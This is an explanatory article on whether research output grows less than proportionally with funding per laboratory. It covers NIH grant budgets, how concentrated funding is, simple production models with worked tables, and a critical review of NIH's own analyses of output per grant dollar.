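# Diminishing returns to research funding per investigator and per laboratory

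## How research money is divided, and what diminishing returns means

Research funding has diminishing returns when a scientist or laboratory that receives more money produces more science, but not in proportion. Doubling a laboratory's budget might, for example, produce only one and a half times as many papers. The idea comes from economics, and it matters to science policy because public funders have a fixed sum to divide and far more applicants than they can support. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, approved 13% of applications for research project grants in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). If its best-funded laboratories turn extra money into less science than other laboratories would, NIH could get more science from the same budget by spreading it more widely. In 2017 it proposed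 to limit the grants one scientist could hold, then dropped the plan. It proposed a similar limit in June 2026. NIH's *Feedback Sought* (2026), which announced the newer proposal, cites several studies suggesting that output "does not increase proportionally as funding accumulates in a single laboratory".

Most of the evidence is recent and North American. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed the literature up to March 2018 and found 92 relevant papers, more than half of them about the United States and Canada. Only 24 compared the size of researchers' funding with their performance. Most of those found stagnant or diminishing returns above some threshold, which varied by field and country.

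### What a grant pays for

A university laboratory is usually a small group led by a principal investigator (PI), the scientist responsible for its research and grants. Technicians, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers ("postdocs", who have doctorates but hold temporary posts) do much of the daily work. Legally, the grant money goes to the university, not the PI.

The standard NIH grant is the R01. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* describes it as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project". It runs for one to five years, and NIH sets no general ceiling on its budget. A principal investigator (PI) can compete to renew an R01 and may hold several at once. In fiscal year 2025, NIH spent $26.5 billion on research project grants (RPGs), the wider class that includes the R01, and $20.8 billion of that went to R01s and their close equivalents.

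The Association of American Medical Colleges gives a sample budget for a laboratory R01 in *Breaking Down the Costs of Federal Research at Universities* (2025). The direct costs are $445,000, most of which goes to people: $60,000 towards the PI's salary, $130,000 for technicians and staff scientists, and $115,000 for postdocs and graduate students. The rest is $60,000 for equipment, $55,000 for supplies, $20,000 for students' tuition and $5,000 for travel. The university then adds indirect costs for buildings, power, waste disposal and administration. It charges these at an agreed rate, here 50%, on everything except equipment and tuition. This adds $182,500, for a total of $627,500. The actual average for R01-equivalent awards was close to that, at $606,438 in fiscal year 2024. It rose to $664,005 the next year, probably in part because NIH paid for more grants in advance.

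In the specimen budget, each dollar of direct costs becomes $1.41 of total costs. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, uses a rule of thumb of $1.50. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) reports that 28% of the money NIH awarded in fiscal year 2025 went to overhead, which implies about $1.39. Studies are harder to compare because some researchers measure funding in direct costs and others in total costs. A laboratory with $400,000 in direct costs is a good deal larger than one with $400,000 in total costs.

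A PI who wins a second grant can hire more people with it, but the PI's own working week stays the same length. NIH's benchmark stipends for fiscal year 2025 were $28,788 for a doctoral student and $62,652 for a new postdoc (Seger 2025, *Washington Update*), so another R01 can pay for several of either.

### Who gets the money

Francis Collins, then director of NIH, reported that 10% of NIH-funded investigators received over 40% of the agency's funding (NIH, 2017). Wahls found that about 19% of the 25,674 investigators who had project grants in fiscal year 2015 received half the money.

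The gap is widest at the top. In *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021) examined the 34,936 PIs whom NIH supported in fiscal year 2020. The top 1%, 349 people, received a median of $4.8 million each that year, compared with $0.4 million for everyone else. Their share of project-grant money had grown from 8% in 1998 to nearly 10%. That increase was worth about $420 million a year, or about 800 average grants. Inequality rose while Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, rose again after the budget cuts of 2013, and fell somewhat from 2018.

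PIs with several grants have also become more common. By Lauer and Roychowdhury's counts, about 4% of funded PIs held three or more project grants in 1995 and about 11% did in 2020. In 2025 the figure was 10.7%, and 1.2% held five or more, according to NIH's *Request for Information* (2026). But the number of grants a PI holds doesn't reliably indicate how much money they receive. Among the top 1% of PIs by funding in 2020, a fifth held a single grant, evidently a very large one.

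All these shares leave out scientists who applied and got nothing. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) includes them in its figures for Quebec, where about a fifth of the 12,720 researchers in the data had no grant. Roughly 20% of the Quebec researchers in health and in social science shared 80% of the money between 1998 and 2012. Some of the apparent difference from NIH arises because the Quebec figures count researchers without grants.

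A skewed distribution of funding is not necessarily wasteful. Collins said in 2017 that the skew would be fine if it were the best way to get results. Scientists differ in ability, and those differences affect the best way to split a budget. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) inferred researchers' productivity from how much salary they said they would give up for research funds. They estimated that, within a broad field, the researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th, which they treat as a plausible upper bound. Judging whether NIH's distribution is good requires knowing what each laboratory would do with more or less money.

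### Average return, marginal return and elasticity

For now, output means a count of papers, which is a crude measure. A laboratory's average return is its output divided by all the money it receives. Its marginal return is the extra output from the next dollar. The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by 1%. Mongeon and colleagues cite an analysis by Nag and others of 720 American bioscientists, in which a 10% larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5% more articles, an elasticity of about 0.75.

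Researchers often assume that the elasticity is the same at every level of funding, which gives a power law:

output = a × funding^b

In the formula output = a × funding^b, the constant a reflects the laboratory's general productivity, and b is the elasticity. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln(output) = ln(a) + b × ln(funding), so an analyst can estimate b by plotting ln(output) against ln(funding) and measuring the slope. The average return, output divided by funding, is a × funding^(b−1), and the marginal return is b times the average return.

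Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, explain what b means for a funder that must choose between "many small" grants and "few big" ones when its budget is fixed and the scientists are equally able.

- If b is below 1, output per dollar falls as a grant grows, and many small grants yield more in total.
- If b equals 1, output per dollar is the same at every size, and the division makes no difference.
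- If b is above 1, perhaps because people in a large group spur one another on, a few big grants yield more.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with b = 0.5, where output grows with the square root of funding. Let a laboratory on $200,000 produce ten papers. On $800,000, four times the money, it produces twenty: output has doubled, and output per dollar has halved. A funder with $800,000 has these choices:

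| Laboratories | Money for each | Papers from each | Papers in total | Average return per $100,000 | Marginal return per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800,000 | 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | $400,000 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | $200,000 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 2.5 |

When a laboratory's output is proportional to its funding raised to the power b, the effect of splitting a fixed budget equally between two laboratories depends on b. With b = 0.5, the two together produce about 41% more than one laboratory with the whole budget, since 2 × √½ is about 1.41. The gain falls to about 19% with b = 0.75, and with b = 1.2 the split reduces output by about 13%.

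The power law describes laboratories only within the range of grants that someone has observed. If it held for grants of any size, any b below 1 would mean that the funder should keep splitting the money forever, and 80 laboratories with $10,000 each would do better than every row of the table. But $10,000 does not cover half a doctoral student's stipend. Fortin and Currie saw hints in their Canadian data that extra money made no visible difference below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year.

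### Diminishing does not mean zero

The laboratory on $800,000 is the least efficient of the three kinds in the table, but it still publishes twice as much as the laboratory on $200,000. At its current funding level, extra money adds papers at a rate of 1.25 per $100,000. If the funder cut its grant and saved the money, fewer papers would be published. A cut is justified only if the money actually reaches another laboratory with a higher marginal return.

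Output can also level off as funding rises, making the marginal return zero, or fall, making it negative. Mongeon and colleagues mention earlier studies that reported both patterns. Either is a much stronger claim than diminishing returns. A power law with a positive b cannot represent either pattern, because its curve never stops rising, so Mongeon and colleagues also drew curves by local regression, which does not assume one formula for the whole curve.

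The average return on funding can fall while the marginal return stays constant. Imagine PIs who can each publish two papers with no grant, on their university salaries, and who publish one more for every $100,000 they receive. On $200,000, a PI publishes four papers, or 2 per $100,000. On $800,000, a PI publishes ten, or 1.25 per $100,000. Output has grown less than proportionally to funding, and an analyst who fitted a power law to those two points would get b of about 0.66. But the marginal return is still one paper per $100,000. With two of these PIs and $800,000 to spend, the funder gets twelve papers whether it gives everything to one or half to each. This is a practical concern because some studies, such as Fortin and Currie's, counted all of a grantee's papers without trying to separate those that the grant had paid for.

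### One more dollar, one more laboratory, a larger field

Even a trustworthy value of b measures only what more money adds inside an existing laboratory, not what another laboratory adds or what a larger budget does for a whole field. People who argue about research funding often confuse these three effects.

Suppose a field has 100 identical laboratories with $400,000 each and b = 0.5, and its funder receives another $40 million. If the funder doubles every grant, the field's output rises by 41%. If it sets up 100 new laboratories as good as the old ones, output doubles. Returns can therefore diminish strongly within each laboratory without diminishing for the field's budget as a whole.

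The result then depends on whether the new laboratories are as good as the old ones. Wahls notes that about 60,000 applicants won no NIH project grant in the five years to 2015, so willing scientists are not scarce. But NIH's reviewers had passed them over, and if the reviewers have any skill, the next laboratory funded will on average be weaker than the last. How much weaker is an empirical question that b does not help answer.

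The return to funding a whole field can be lower or higher than the number of papers from its laboratories suggests. It can be lower because groups racing to the same result publish separate papers on one discovery, and higher because a method developed in one laboratory may save years of work in many others. A field that grows fast may also run short of trained people or tractable problems.

People also confuse the return to one grant with the return to all of a PI's funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* describes program officers who credit papers directly to the grant they awarded, even though the PI holds several grants and each may affect the work done under the others.

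Whether returns appear to diminish can depend on whether universities or individual researchers are studied. According to Mongeon and colleagues, McAllister and Wagner compared universities' research spending with their papers in 11 fields around 1980 and found strong signs of a linear relationship. Later studies of individual researchers mostly found that output rose less than in proportion to funding. These findings can both be true if universities grow mainly by adding laboratories. The pattern has exceptions, though. In Flemish universities in the 1990s, Moed and others found a marked drop in papers per researcher in the departments with the most externally funded staff.

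## Theory: why larger laboratories might produce less, or more, per dollar

In a 1985 essay in *Cell*, "Limits to growth: In biology, small science is good science", the biochemist Bruce Alberts argued that large laboratories were in general "less efficient and less interesting than smaller ones". He had heard symposium hosts praise speakers for putting their names to more than fifty papers a year. He thought biologists had picked up the idea that bigger is better from an economy in which giant factories had replaced thousands of corner bakeries. But "doing good science is very different from producing bread", he wrote in the opening paragraph, which Moran (2008) reprints in *Small Science Is Good Science?*.

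Alberts argued that one person can manage only so much grant-funded work. Beyond that point, according to Wahls's summary of the essay, a laboratory becomes less productive and a poor place to train, and its head becomes a "science manager" who spends nearly all day on grant writing and administration. Alberts wanted funders to cap the total that any investigator could receive. He was arguing mostly from experience, since 22 of the 24 studies of funding and performance that Aagaard and colleagues found appeared in 2010 or later, after his essay.

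### Why returns might fall

A PI who can spend 20 hours a week supervising can give five trainees four hours each, but twenty trainees only one hour each. Jon Lorsch, director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), NIH's institute for basic biomedical science, called this a problem of "bandwidth" in a 2015 post on NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity* page. Bertolotti and colleagues include the same limit in their model, in which research requires both money and the researcher's own time. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling the money alone does not.

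Delegating supervision to postdocs eases the limit. As an undergraduate, Alberts joined a Harvard laboratory of about 37 people and in practice worked for one of its postdocs, as he told Gitschier (2012), in *Scientist Citizen*. The arrangement went well and led to two papers. As a doctoral student in the same laboratory, he then spent two years on an experiment before discovering that one of its basic steps did not work. Francis Crick, who was visiting, asked about that step straight away. Alberts doesn't blame the size of the laboratory, and he thinks students need room to make their own discoveries, but closer supervision might have caught the mistake.

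Output per head can also fall as a group grows even if no one becomes less productive. Cook and colleagues (2015), in *Research groups*, suggest that the PI may contribute more than anyone else, so each new member dilutes the PI's share. Suppose the PI produces two papers a year and every other member produces half a paper. A group of five, including the PI, then publishes four papers, or 0.8 per head, while a group of fifteen publishes nine, or 0.6 per head. Moving a trainee from a large group to a small one raises total output if crowding causes the decline, but leaves it unchanged if dilution does. With dilution, the funder gains only by setting up another PI who would otherwise have done less research.

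Grant writing and administration take time too. Lorsch argued that they take more time as a laboratory grows. The neurobiologist David Hubel (2009) complained that leaders of groups with 5 to 20 trainees sat in offices with little or no time for bench work, and he urged them to form smaller groups. Respondents to Bertolotti and colleagues' survey spent an average of 6.7 hours a week on fundraising in the natural sciences and 4.9 in medicine. Across all fields, they spent an average of 18.5 hours a week on research.

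Concentrating money may not increase the time researchers lose to seeking funding. A PI with one large, secure grant may write fewer proposals than a PI with three small ones, leaving reviewers fewer to read. In Bertolotti and colleagues' model, roughly tripling everyone's guaranteed funding leads researchers to spend less time seeking funding and about 25% more time on research. The time lost probably depends on how a funder distributes money as well as on how much each laboratory gets.

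Larger groups are also harder to coordinate, since five people form 10 possible pairs and twenty form 190. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) lists bureaucracy and competition for the same equipment as further drawbacks of size. An essay in the journal *eLife*, *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms*, describes two scientists in one building who did not know that their laboratories were doing the same experiment. That example concerns a large institution, and the essay offers only a suspicion that large laboratories have the same problem.

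Finally, a sensible PI funds the best ideas first. Suppose a PI has four possible projects, each costing $100,000, and expects them to yield four, three, two and one papers. The first $200,000 buys seven papers and the next $200,000 buys three, even if the PI has unlimited time. Returns diminish in this way only to the extent that the PI can rank the projects in advance. Alberts could not do this for his doctorate. The theories he set out to test failed, and he wrote his thesis about something he had noticed along the way.

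Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, give a more general argument that returns should diminish for anyone who spends rationally. If a group would get better value from a higher rate of spending than its grant allows, it could run a small operation for part of the grant period and a large one for the rest, averaging the two. This would remove any stretch of the curve where returns rise. But the argument requires work that can be divided into short periods, and Navascués and Budroni concede that a thousand postdocs would not get far with a new line of research in one day. Returns can rise where the work, or something it needs, cannot be divided into small units.

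### Why returns might rise

Alberts accepted that some biology needs scale. His essay helped make him chairman of a National Academy of Sciences committee on whether to sequence the human genome, which was then estimated to require 10,000 person-years of work. The committee backed the project but advised against large-scale sequencing until the cost fell below 50 cents per base pair.

Ordinary laboratories also have fixed costs. A microscope costs the same whether two people use it or ten, and in AI research a single large experiment can have a high fixed cost in computing power. Suppose a laboratory must spend $100,000 a year before it can do any experiments, and then publishes one paper for every further $50,000. It would publish two papers on $200,000 and six on $400,000, so doubling its funding would triple its output.

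Laboratories can share equipment, however. Around 1970, the National Academies' *The World of Biological Research* reported that even where biologists depended on a large facility, such as a primate colony or a marine station, many small groups used it to pursue their own questions. Sharing moves the economy of scale from the laboratory to the university. Consistent with this, a review of 60 empirical studies by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found economies of scale more often than diseconomies at universities and institutes, while the smaller number of studies on laboratories and projects gave mixed results. A whole field can also have economies of scale. The National Academies credited federal funding with creating a market large enough for manufacturers to mass-produce scientific instruments and keep prices down.

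Specialist staff are another indivisible input, since a laboratory of three can't keep a full-time microscopist busy. The National Academies found that the average PI in the life sciences worked with 6.5 other people, typically two other senior scientists, two technicians and two or three graduate students. It considered this "close to optimal", because technicians took on the routine work and the group mixed experience with youth. But this judgement did not rest on a comparison of these groups' output with that of larger or smaller ones.

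People also make each other more productive. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, treat every pair of colleagues as a source of strength. If each of N members contributes p and each pair contributes q, then:

strength = pN + qN(N−1)/2

The number of pairs of colleagues grows faster than the number of people in a group, so the group's research strength does too. Above a certain size, members can't keep up with all their colleagues, the group splits into subgroups, and strength grows roughly in proportion to headcount. Kenna and Berche fitted this model to the scores that peer reviewers gave British university research in 2008. They estimated this threshold at about 12 people in applied mathematics, 21 in biology and 25 in physics, but could not detect one in pure mathematics, where people often work alone. A new member adds most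 to a group just below the threshold. In a group less than half the threshold size, which they call below "critical mass", a new member adds less than in a large group.

These results apply only loosely to laboratories. A "group" here was everyone a university submitted in one subject, often under several PIs, and Kenna and Berche counted people, not dollars. Good groups also attract staff, which would make size a result of quality. Kenna and Berche treat this as a secondary effect because it would not by itself produce a sudden change in slope. A follow-up, *Academic research groups* (2015), notes that several citation analyses found no sign of critical mass in the popular sense of a threshold below which research is poor.

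Size also helps a laboratory survive failure. If every project has an even chance of failing, a PI with one project has a 50% chance of having nothing to show when the grant comes up for renewal. With four independent projects, the chance is about 6%. The larger laboratory has no more successes per dollar, but it is more likely to keep its trained staff and can more safely pursue slow problems. Alberts began trying to copy double-stranded DNA in a test tube in 1960, succeeded in 1976, and needed about six more years to learn what each of the proteins involved did. A funder could provide much of the same security by giving small laboratories longer grants.

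### The most efficient size

With both sets of mechanisms at work, output follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while a laboratory is too small to work well, then steeply, then slowly again as the PI runs out of time and good ideas. The simplest version adds a fixed cost to the power law:

output = a × (funding − fixed cost)^b

The table assumes a fixed cost of $100,000 and b = 0.5. The value of a is chosen so that a laboratory with $200,000 publishes ten papers. The last column shows, for each laboratory size, how many papers a funder gets by dividing $800,000 among laboratories of that size.

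| Money for each laboratory | Papers from each | Average return per $100,000 | Papers from $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $133,000 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 35 |
| $200,000 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| $400,000 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 35 |
| $800,000 | 26.5 | 3.3 | 26 |

The most efficient size under this formula is the fixed cost divided by (1 − b), which is $200,000 here and would be $400,000 if b were 0.75. It depends on how expensive it is to get started and how slowly returns diminish afterwards, and both vary between fields. Including a fixed cost also avoids the plain power law's absurd implication that a funder should keep splitting grants forever.

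The most efficient laboratory size is the one with the highest average return per dollar. The average rises as long as the next dollar yields more than the average dollar so far, so it peaks only after the marginal return has started to fall. Wahls reads NIH data as showing that the marginal return peaks at about $400,000 a year in total costs. He misses the distinction between marginal and average returns when he calls that amount the "sweet spot" for funding, and he suggests that smaller laboratories lack critical mass. If his reading is right, and a laboratory with no money produces nothing, then the average return is still rising at $400,000 and the most efficient size is larger.

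### Dividing money among unequal scientists

So far the laboratories have been identical. Now suppose scientist i, with funding F_i, produces A_i × F_i^b, where A_i is the scientist's productivity and b is between 0 and 1 and the same for everyone. A funder with a fixed budget wants the largest total output.

If one scientist's next dollar would yield more than another's, the funder can raise the total by moving a dollar. At the best division, therefore, every scientist has the same marginal return, λ:

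b × A_i × F_i^(b−1) = λ

Solving for F_i gives F_i = (b × A_i / λ)^(1/(1−b)). Since b and λ are the same for everyone, each scientist's funding should be proportional to A_i^(1/(1−b)).

A scientist who is twice as productive as a colleague should then get 4 times as much money if b = 0.5, and 16 times as much if b = 0.75. When returns diminish more slowly, the more productive scientist can receive more money before an extra dollar would produce more if it went to the colleague.

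Dividing the funding wrongly reduces total output by less than one might expect from these ratios. The next table shows the total output of two such scientists as a share of the maximum.

| Division of the budget | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best division (4 to 1, or 16 to 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Equal grants | 95% | 88% |
| Everything to the better scientist | 89% | 98% |

Diminishing returns alone therefore do not justify equal grants or a uniform cap. Suppose b = 0.5 and the two scientists have $450,000 and $50,000. If the surplus goes to the weaker scientist, a cap of $400,000 raises output by 1%, but a cap of $250,000 lowers it by 4%.

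All this assumes that the funder knows each A_i in advance. If it can't tell the scientists apart, it does best to give them equal grants. If it has some information, it should base grants on each scientist's expected productivity, allowing for measurement error. A scientist who looks twice as productive on a noisy measure may on average be only 1.5 times as productive, which would justify 2.25 times the money at b = 0.5, not 4 times. Bertolotti and colleagues found that rank, past output and personal characteristics did little to predict who had too much or too little money. In their model, the main problem is that the wrong people have the large budgets. Moving money and duties between researchers could raise output by 160%, which they regard as an upper bound, and would make research budgets slightly less unequal.

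A funder might instead learn from each round of grants. Navascués and Budroni propose a "rule of three", which gives scientists money in proportion to their output in the previous round. Suppose b = 0.5 and two scientists start with equal grants, but one is twice as productive as the other. The more productive scientist gets 2 times as much money as the other in the second round, 2.8 times in the third and 3.4 times in the fourth. The ratio approaches 4, which maximises their total output. But the rule depends on output being a good guide to productivity. In the simulations of *Talent vs Luck* (2018), where chance often hides ability, equal funding helped 84% of talented people succeed, against 71% for a rule that favoured those who had already succeeded. That study counted successful people, not total output, so it does not directly contradict the formula.

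The formula also assumes that laboratories don't affect one another, and it leaves out the chance that many independent attempts will turn up a rare discovery. Where its assumptions do hold and funding is divided in the best way, each laboratory's output is proportional to its funding, so every laboratory produces the same number of papers per dollar. An analyst who plotted output against funding would see a straight line and might conclude that returns do not diminish, although they diminish inside every laboratory. If the best-funded laboratories produced fewer papers per dollar than the rest, they would be getting too much money, whatever the value of b.

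## NIH studies of output per grant dollar

By 2010, NIH staff had built tools that linked published papers to the agency's grants, mainly through authors' acknowledgements, so NIH could check whether its best-funded laboratories produced less science per dollar. Several NIH officials and one biochemist outside the agency then compared grantees with different amounts of money, and mostly found that output grew less than proportionally with funding. The thresholds they reported ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million a year in total costs, partly because they did not all measure the same thing. Because they compared different scientists rather than following the same laboratories as their funding changed, differences in ability may explain some of the pattern.

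### Papers and funding at NIGMS

Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, posted the earliest analysis on the institute's blog in September 2010 (NIGMS, 2010). He studied the 2,938 scientists whom NIGMS was supporting through an R01 or a P01 in fiscal year 2006 (a P01 supports several linked projects). For each investigator, he added up that year's direct costs from all NIH R01s and P01s and counted the papers linked to those grants from 2007 to mid-2010. He also averaged the impact factors of the journals that published the papers. A journal's impact factor reflects how often other papers cite its recent articles. He avoided counting citations to the papers themselves because older papers have had more time to collect them.

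The median investigator had $220,000 in direct costs and six linked papers, in journals with an average impact factor of 5.5. Berg then grouped the investigators by funding. The median number of papers and the median impact factor both rose with funding until they peaked at around $700,000, more than three times what the median investigator had.

Two months later, NIGMS published a new plot of the same data with a point for every investigator. Berg now wrote that the number of papers "appeared to reach a plateau". The plot also showed that output varied widely at every level of funding. The correlation between direct costs and number of papers was 0.14, so a straight line would account for about 2% of the variation in papers.

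A low correlation is not evidence of diminishing returns, because it measures how scattered the points are and is a poor guide to how steeply output rises. The average number of papers could double whenever funding doubled, and the correlation would still be low if output varied enough among scientists with the same funding. In 2011 Berg examined 789 R01s that NIGMS had awarded in 2006, with median direct costs of $195,000. The middle half of these grants produced 4 to 11 papers and 26 to 156 citations each.

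The correlation also depends on whom the analyst includes. Katz and Matter (2017), in *On the Biomedical Elite*, used NIH records on nearly 90,000 PIs from 1985 to 2015 and found that funding strongly predicted the usual measures of scientific output. Funding in their data varied widely. In 2010, median funding was $1.45 million for the top tenth of PIs and $140,000 for the bottom 40%. Berg left out everyone without an R01 or P01 and measured funding in a single year. Both choices would tend to weaken the correlation.

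Berg called his analysis preliminary and said readers should view it "with some skepticism". He cited the crude measures of output, the difficulty of matching papers to grants, the lack of data on money from outside NIH, and differences in how much fields publish. Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, add that some papers from 2007 to 2010 must have come from work funded in other years. This probably makes the curve look flatter than it is, because some PIs in the top group will have had unusually high funding in 2006, and their papers will reflect their smaller usual budgets.

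### The third grant

In 2015, Jon Lorsch, who succeeded Berg, compared the output of investigators' first and third grants. Wahls's 2018 article *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports his figures: a first R01, with $200,000 a year in direct costs, produces about five papers over the funding period, while a third R01 of the same size produces about one more. Wahls infers that about 80% of the money in third grants is unproductive compared with what unfunded investigators could do with it.

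That 80% depends on assuming that a newcomer would also publish five papers, although reviewers have so far preferred other applicants. It also depends on assuming that all five papers exist because of the first grant. A PI without NIH money has no NIH-linked papers, even if the PI publishes every year with other funding. When that PI wins a first R01 and starts acknowledging it, some papers that would have appeared anyway are counted as output of the grant. A third R01 does not gain papers in this way, so the true fall in returns is probably smaller than five to one.

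Diminishing returns may also set in late. Mairesse and colleagues describe a second analysis by Berg, in which investigators with one NIH grant had a median of 11.5 papers and those with two had 23.5. The second grant thus added about as many papers as the first, and the gain dropped well below 11.5 only from the third grant on. (These medians are higher than in Berg's first analysis, so he evidently counted over a longer period or in a different way.) Mairesse and colleagues object that Berg did not hold total funding constant. His figures therefore cannot separate the effect of more money from the effect of more grants.

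Basson, Lorsch and Dorsey repeated the NIGMS analysis in 2016 with better data on funding. They took PIs who held an NIGMS P01 or R01-type grant in fiscal year 2010 and averaged each PI's NIH funding over 2009 to 2011 to smooth out unusual years. They also included large centre grants. According to Mairesse and colleagues, the number of papers published from 2011 to 2015 increased with funding only up to $300,000 a year in direct costs. Citations per paper stayed constant or fell very slightly, so the better-funded PIs did not make up for slower growth in papers by producing more influential ones. Wahls describes a less abrupt change in the same study, with output tapering off above $300,000 and rising slightly further above $500,000.

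The median NIGMS R01 had direct costs of $210,000 in fiscal year 2015, according to NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes*, so the $300,000 threshold is about one and a half median grants. The figures for the best-funded PIs are harder to interpret because Basson and colleagues credited the lead PI of each centre with its whole budget and all its papers. The top of their range therefore mixes single laboratories with organisations made up of many, which could explain the rise above $500,000.

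### Single grants

Other NIH studies analysed grants instead of investigators. The NIH Extramural Nexus blog post *Citations Per Dollar as a Measure of Productivity* (2017) examined 37,909 R01 grants first funded between 2000 and 2010. It compared each grant's total lifetime cost, in 2015 dollars, with its number of citations, adjusted for differences between fields. Over 95% of the grants cost between $1 million and $10 million. Across that range, the logarithm of citation impact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of cost, with a slope below 1. This is the constant-elasticity power law with b less than 1 and no threshold.

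A grant's lifetime cost depends on how long it runs as well as on its annual budget. An R01 that NIH renews twice may cost three times as much as one it never renews, even if the two laboratories are the same size. The slope therefore reflects the returns to both bigger budgets and longer support. Studies of human subjects also cost more than other studies and had less citation impact per dollar, so an analyst who pooled the two would find a lower slope even if returns were constant within each.

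NIH concluded from the power law that it should fund as many scientists as possible, because where power laws apply, "extreme events may be uncommon, but they are not rare". This conflates two uses of the term. A power law linking citations to funding describes how average output changes with money, not how often a grant produces an extraordinary discovery, and the post itself describes the spread of productivity as log-normal. The policy may still be right, but the slope of the power law does not show that it is.

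*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* examined 6,873 new cardiovascular R01 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1980 and 2011. The grants yielded 62,468 articles, about nine each, and 22% of the articles were among the most cited 10% for their topic, type and year. Grants with better reviewer scores produced modestly more of these top articles, but not more per million dollars. This finding mainly concerns how well reviewers predict success. It bears only indirectly on grant size and doesn't show that larger grants were less efficient.

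Michael Lauer, then NIH's deputy director for research outside the agency, nevertheless listed a heart institute study among the "signs of inefficiency" in *Next Generation Investigators NAS Initiative* (Lauer 2017), alongside one from the National Institute of Mental Health. Lorsch had also cited a comparison by Danthi and colleagues of ordinary NIH grants with the shorter, smaller grants from the 2009 economic stimulus. The stimulus grants had about the same citation impact per million dollars. If the two sets of projects were equally good, this suggests constant returns, since with diminishing returns the smaller grants should have done better per dollar.

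### The NIH-wide analysis of 2017

In a January 2017 presentation to a National Academies committee, Lauer extended the argument to all of NIH. Among other measures, he counted each mentor's former trainees who had recently won their first major NIH grants, and he reported no relationship between that number and the mentor's direct costs in fiscal year 2016. But many of the trainees would have left years earlier, when the mentor's funding may have been different. The analysis also included only PIs with at least one such trainee, so it could not show whether well-funded PIs are more likely to have any.

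For the main analysis, NIH devised a points score because it considered dollars and grant counts poor measures of a PI's commitments. It assigned 7 points to an R01 with one PI, 4 to a small R03 grant, and 11 to a large centre grant. NIH first called this the Research Commitment Index and later the Grant Support Index (GSI). An R01's score did not depend on its budget, so returns per point are not the same as returns per dollar.

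Lauer and four colleagues measured output with the relative citation ratio (RCR), NIH's measure of a paper's citations, adjusted for its field and age. They released their results as a preprint in 2017, and NIH used them to justify the limit on grants it proposed that year. The commentary *The data and analysis underlying NIH’s decision to cap research support* questions the validity of both measures and the quality of the data.

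Wahls reproduces a version of the analysis that measures funding in dollars of total costs. It shows the marginal return for a PI's highest RCR, median RCR, and total RCR per year. A funder could add up only the last of these across laboratories. In Wahls's reading, the marginal return is highest at about $400,000 a year, and an extra dollar at $200,000 or $800,000 brings only 25% to 40% as much. Wahls adds that diminishing returns appeared within separate NIH institutes, among "elite" investigators, and in both human and non-human research.

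In the caption, Wahls describes the curves as the first derivative of a Cobb-Douglas production function. With funding as the only input, that function is the power law output = a × funding^b. Its marginal return cannot peak, because it always falls as funding increases when b is below 1 and always rises when b is above 1. The table compares the power law with Wahls's figures, with the marginal return at $400,000 set to 100%.

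| Annual total costs | Power law, b = 0.5 | Power law, b = 0.75 | NIH-wide analysis, as Wahls reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 141% | 119% | 25–40% |
| $400,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $800,000 | 71% | 84% | 25–40% |

The peak must therefore have come from a more flexible curve, whose elasticity changes with funding. Two other accounts of the preprint support this. Mairesse and colleagues say that log output rose with log support at a decreasing rate, whereas a power law would have given a straight line. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, in Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"* (2017), calls NIH's inferred curve "sigmoid", or S-shaped. An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so its marginal return peaks there.

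Bergstrom argues that NIH misread its own plots, because a curve that flattens on logarithmic axes need not flatten on linear ones. The laboratory in the earlier example has a fixed cost of $100,000 and publishes one paper for every further $50,000, however large it grows, so its marginal return is constant after the first $100,000. But on logarithmic axes, the slope is 2 at $200,000, 1.33 at $400,000 and 1.14 at $800,000, so the curve flattens as if returns were diminishing. On such a plot, output per dollar starts to fall only where the slope drops below 1.

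### A plateau in output and a peak in marginal return

Berg's $700,000 and Wahls's $400,000 mark different points on the curve of output against funding. Berg's figure marks a plateau, where another dollar adds no output. Wahls's marks the peak of the marginal return, where another dollar adds more output than it would at any other funding level. Wahls reports his figure under the heading "Productivity peaks at about $400,000 per investigator", which a reader could easily take to mean that output falls beyond that amount. On his figures, output is still growing at $800,000, at a quarter to two-fifths of its peak rate.

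The next table puts the thresholds on the same scale, at $1.50 of total costs for each dollar of direct costs.

| Study | Direct costs | Total costs | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg, 2010 | $700,000 | $1,050,000 | Median papers stop rising |
| Lorsch, 2015 | $400,000 to $600,000 | $600,000 to $900,000 | A third R01 adds about one paper |
| Basson and colleagues, 2016 | $300,000 | $450,000 | Growth in papers tapers off |
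| Lauer and colleagues, 2017 | $267,000 | $400,000 | Marginal return is highest |

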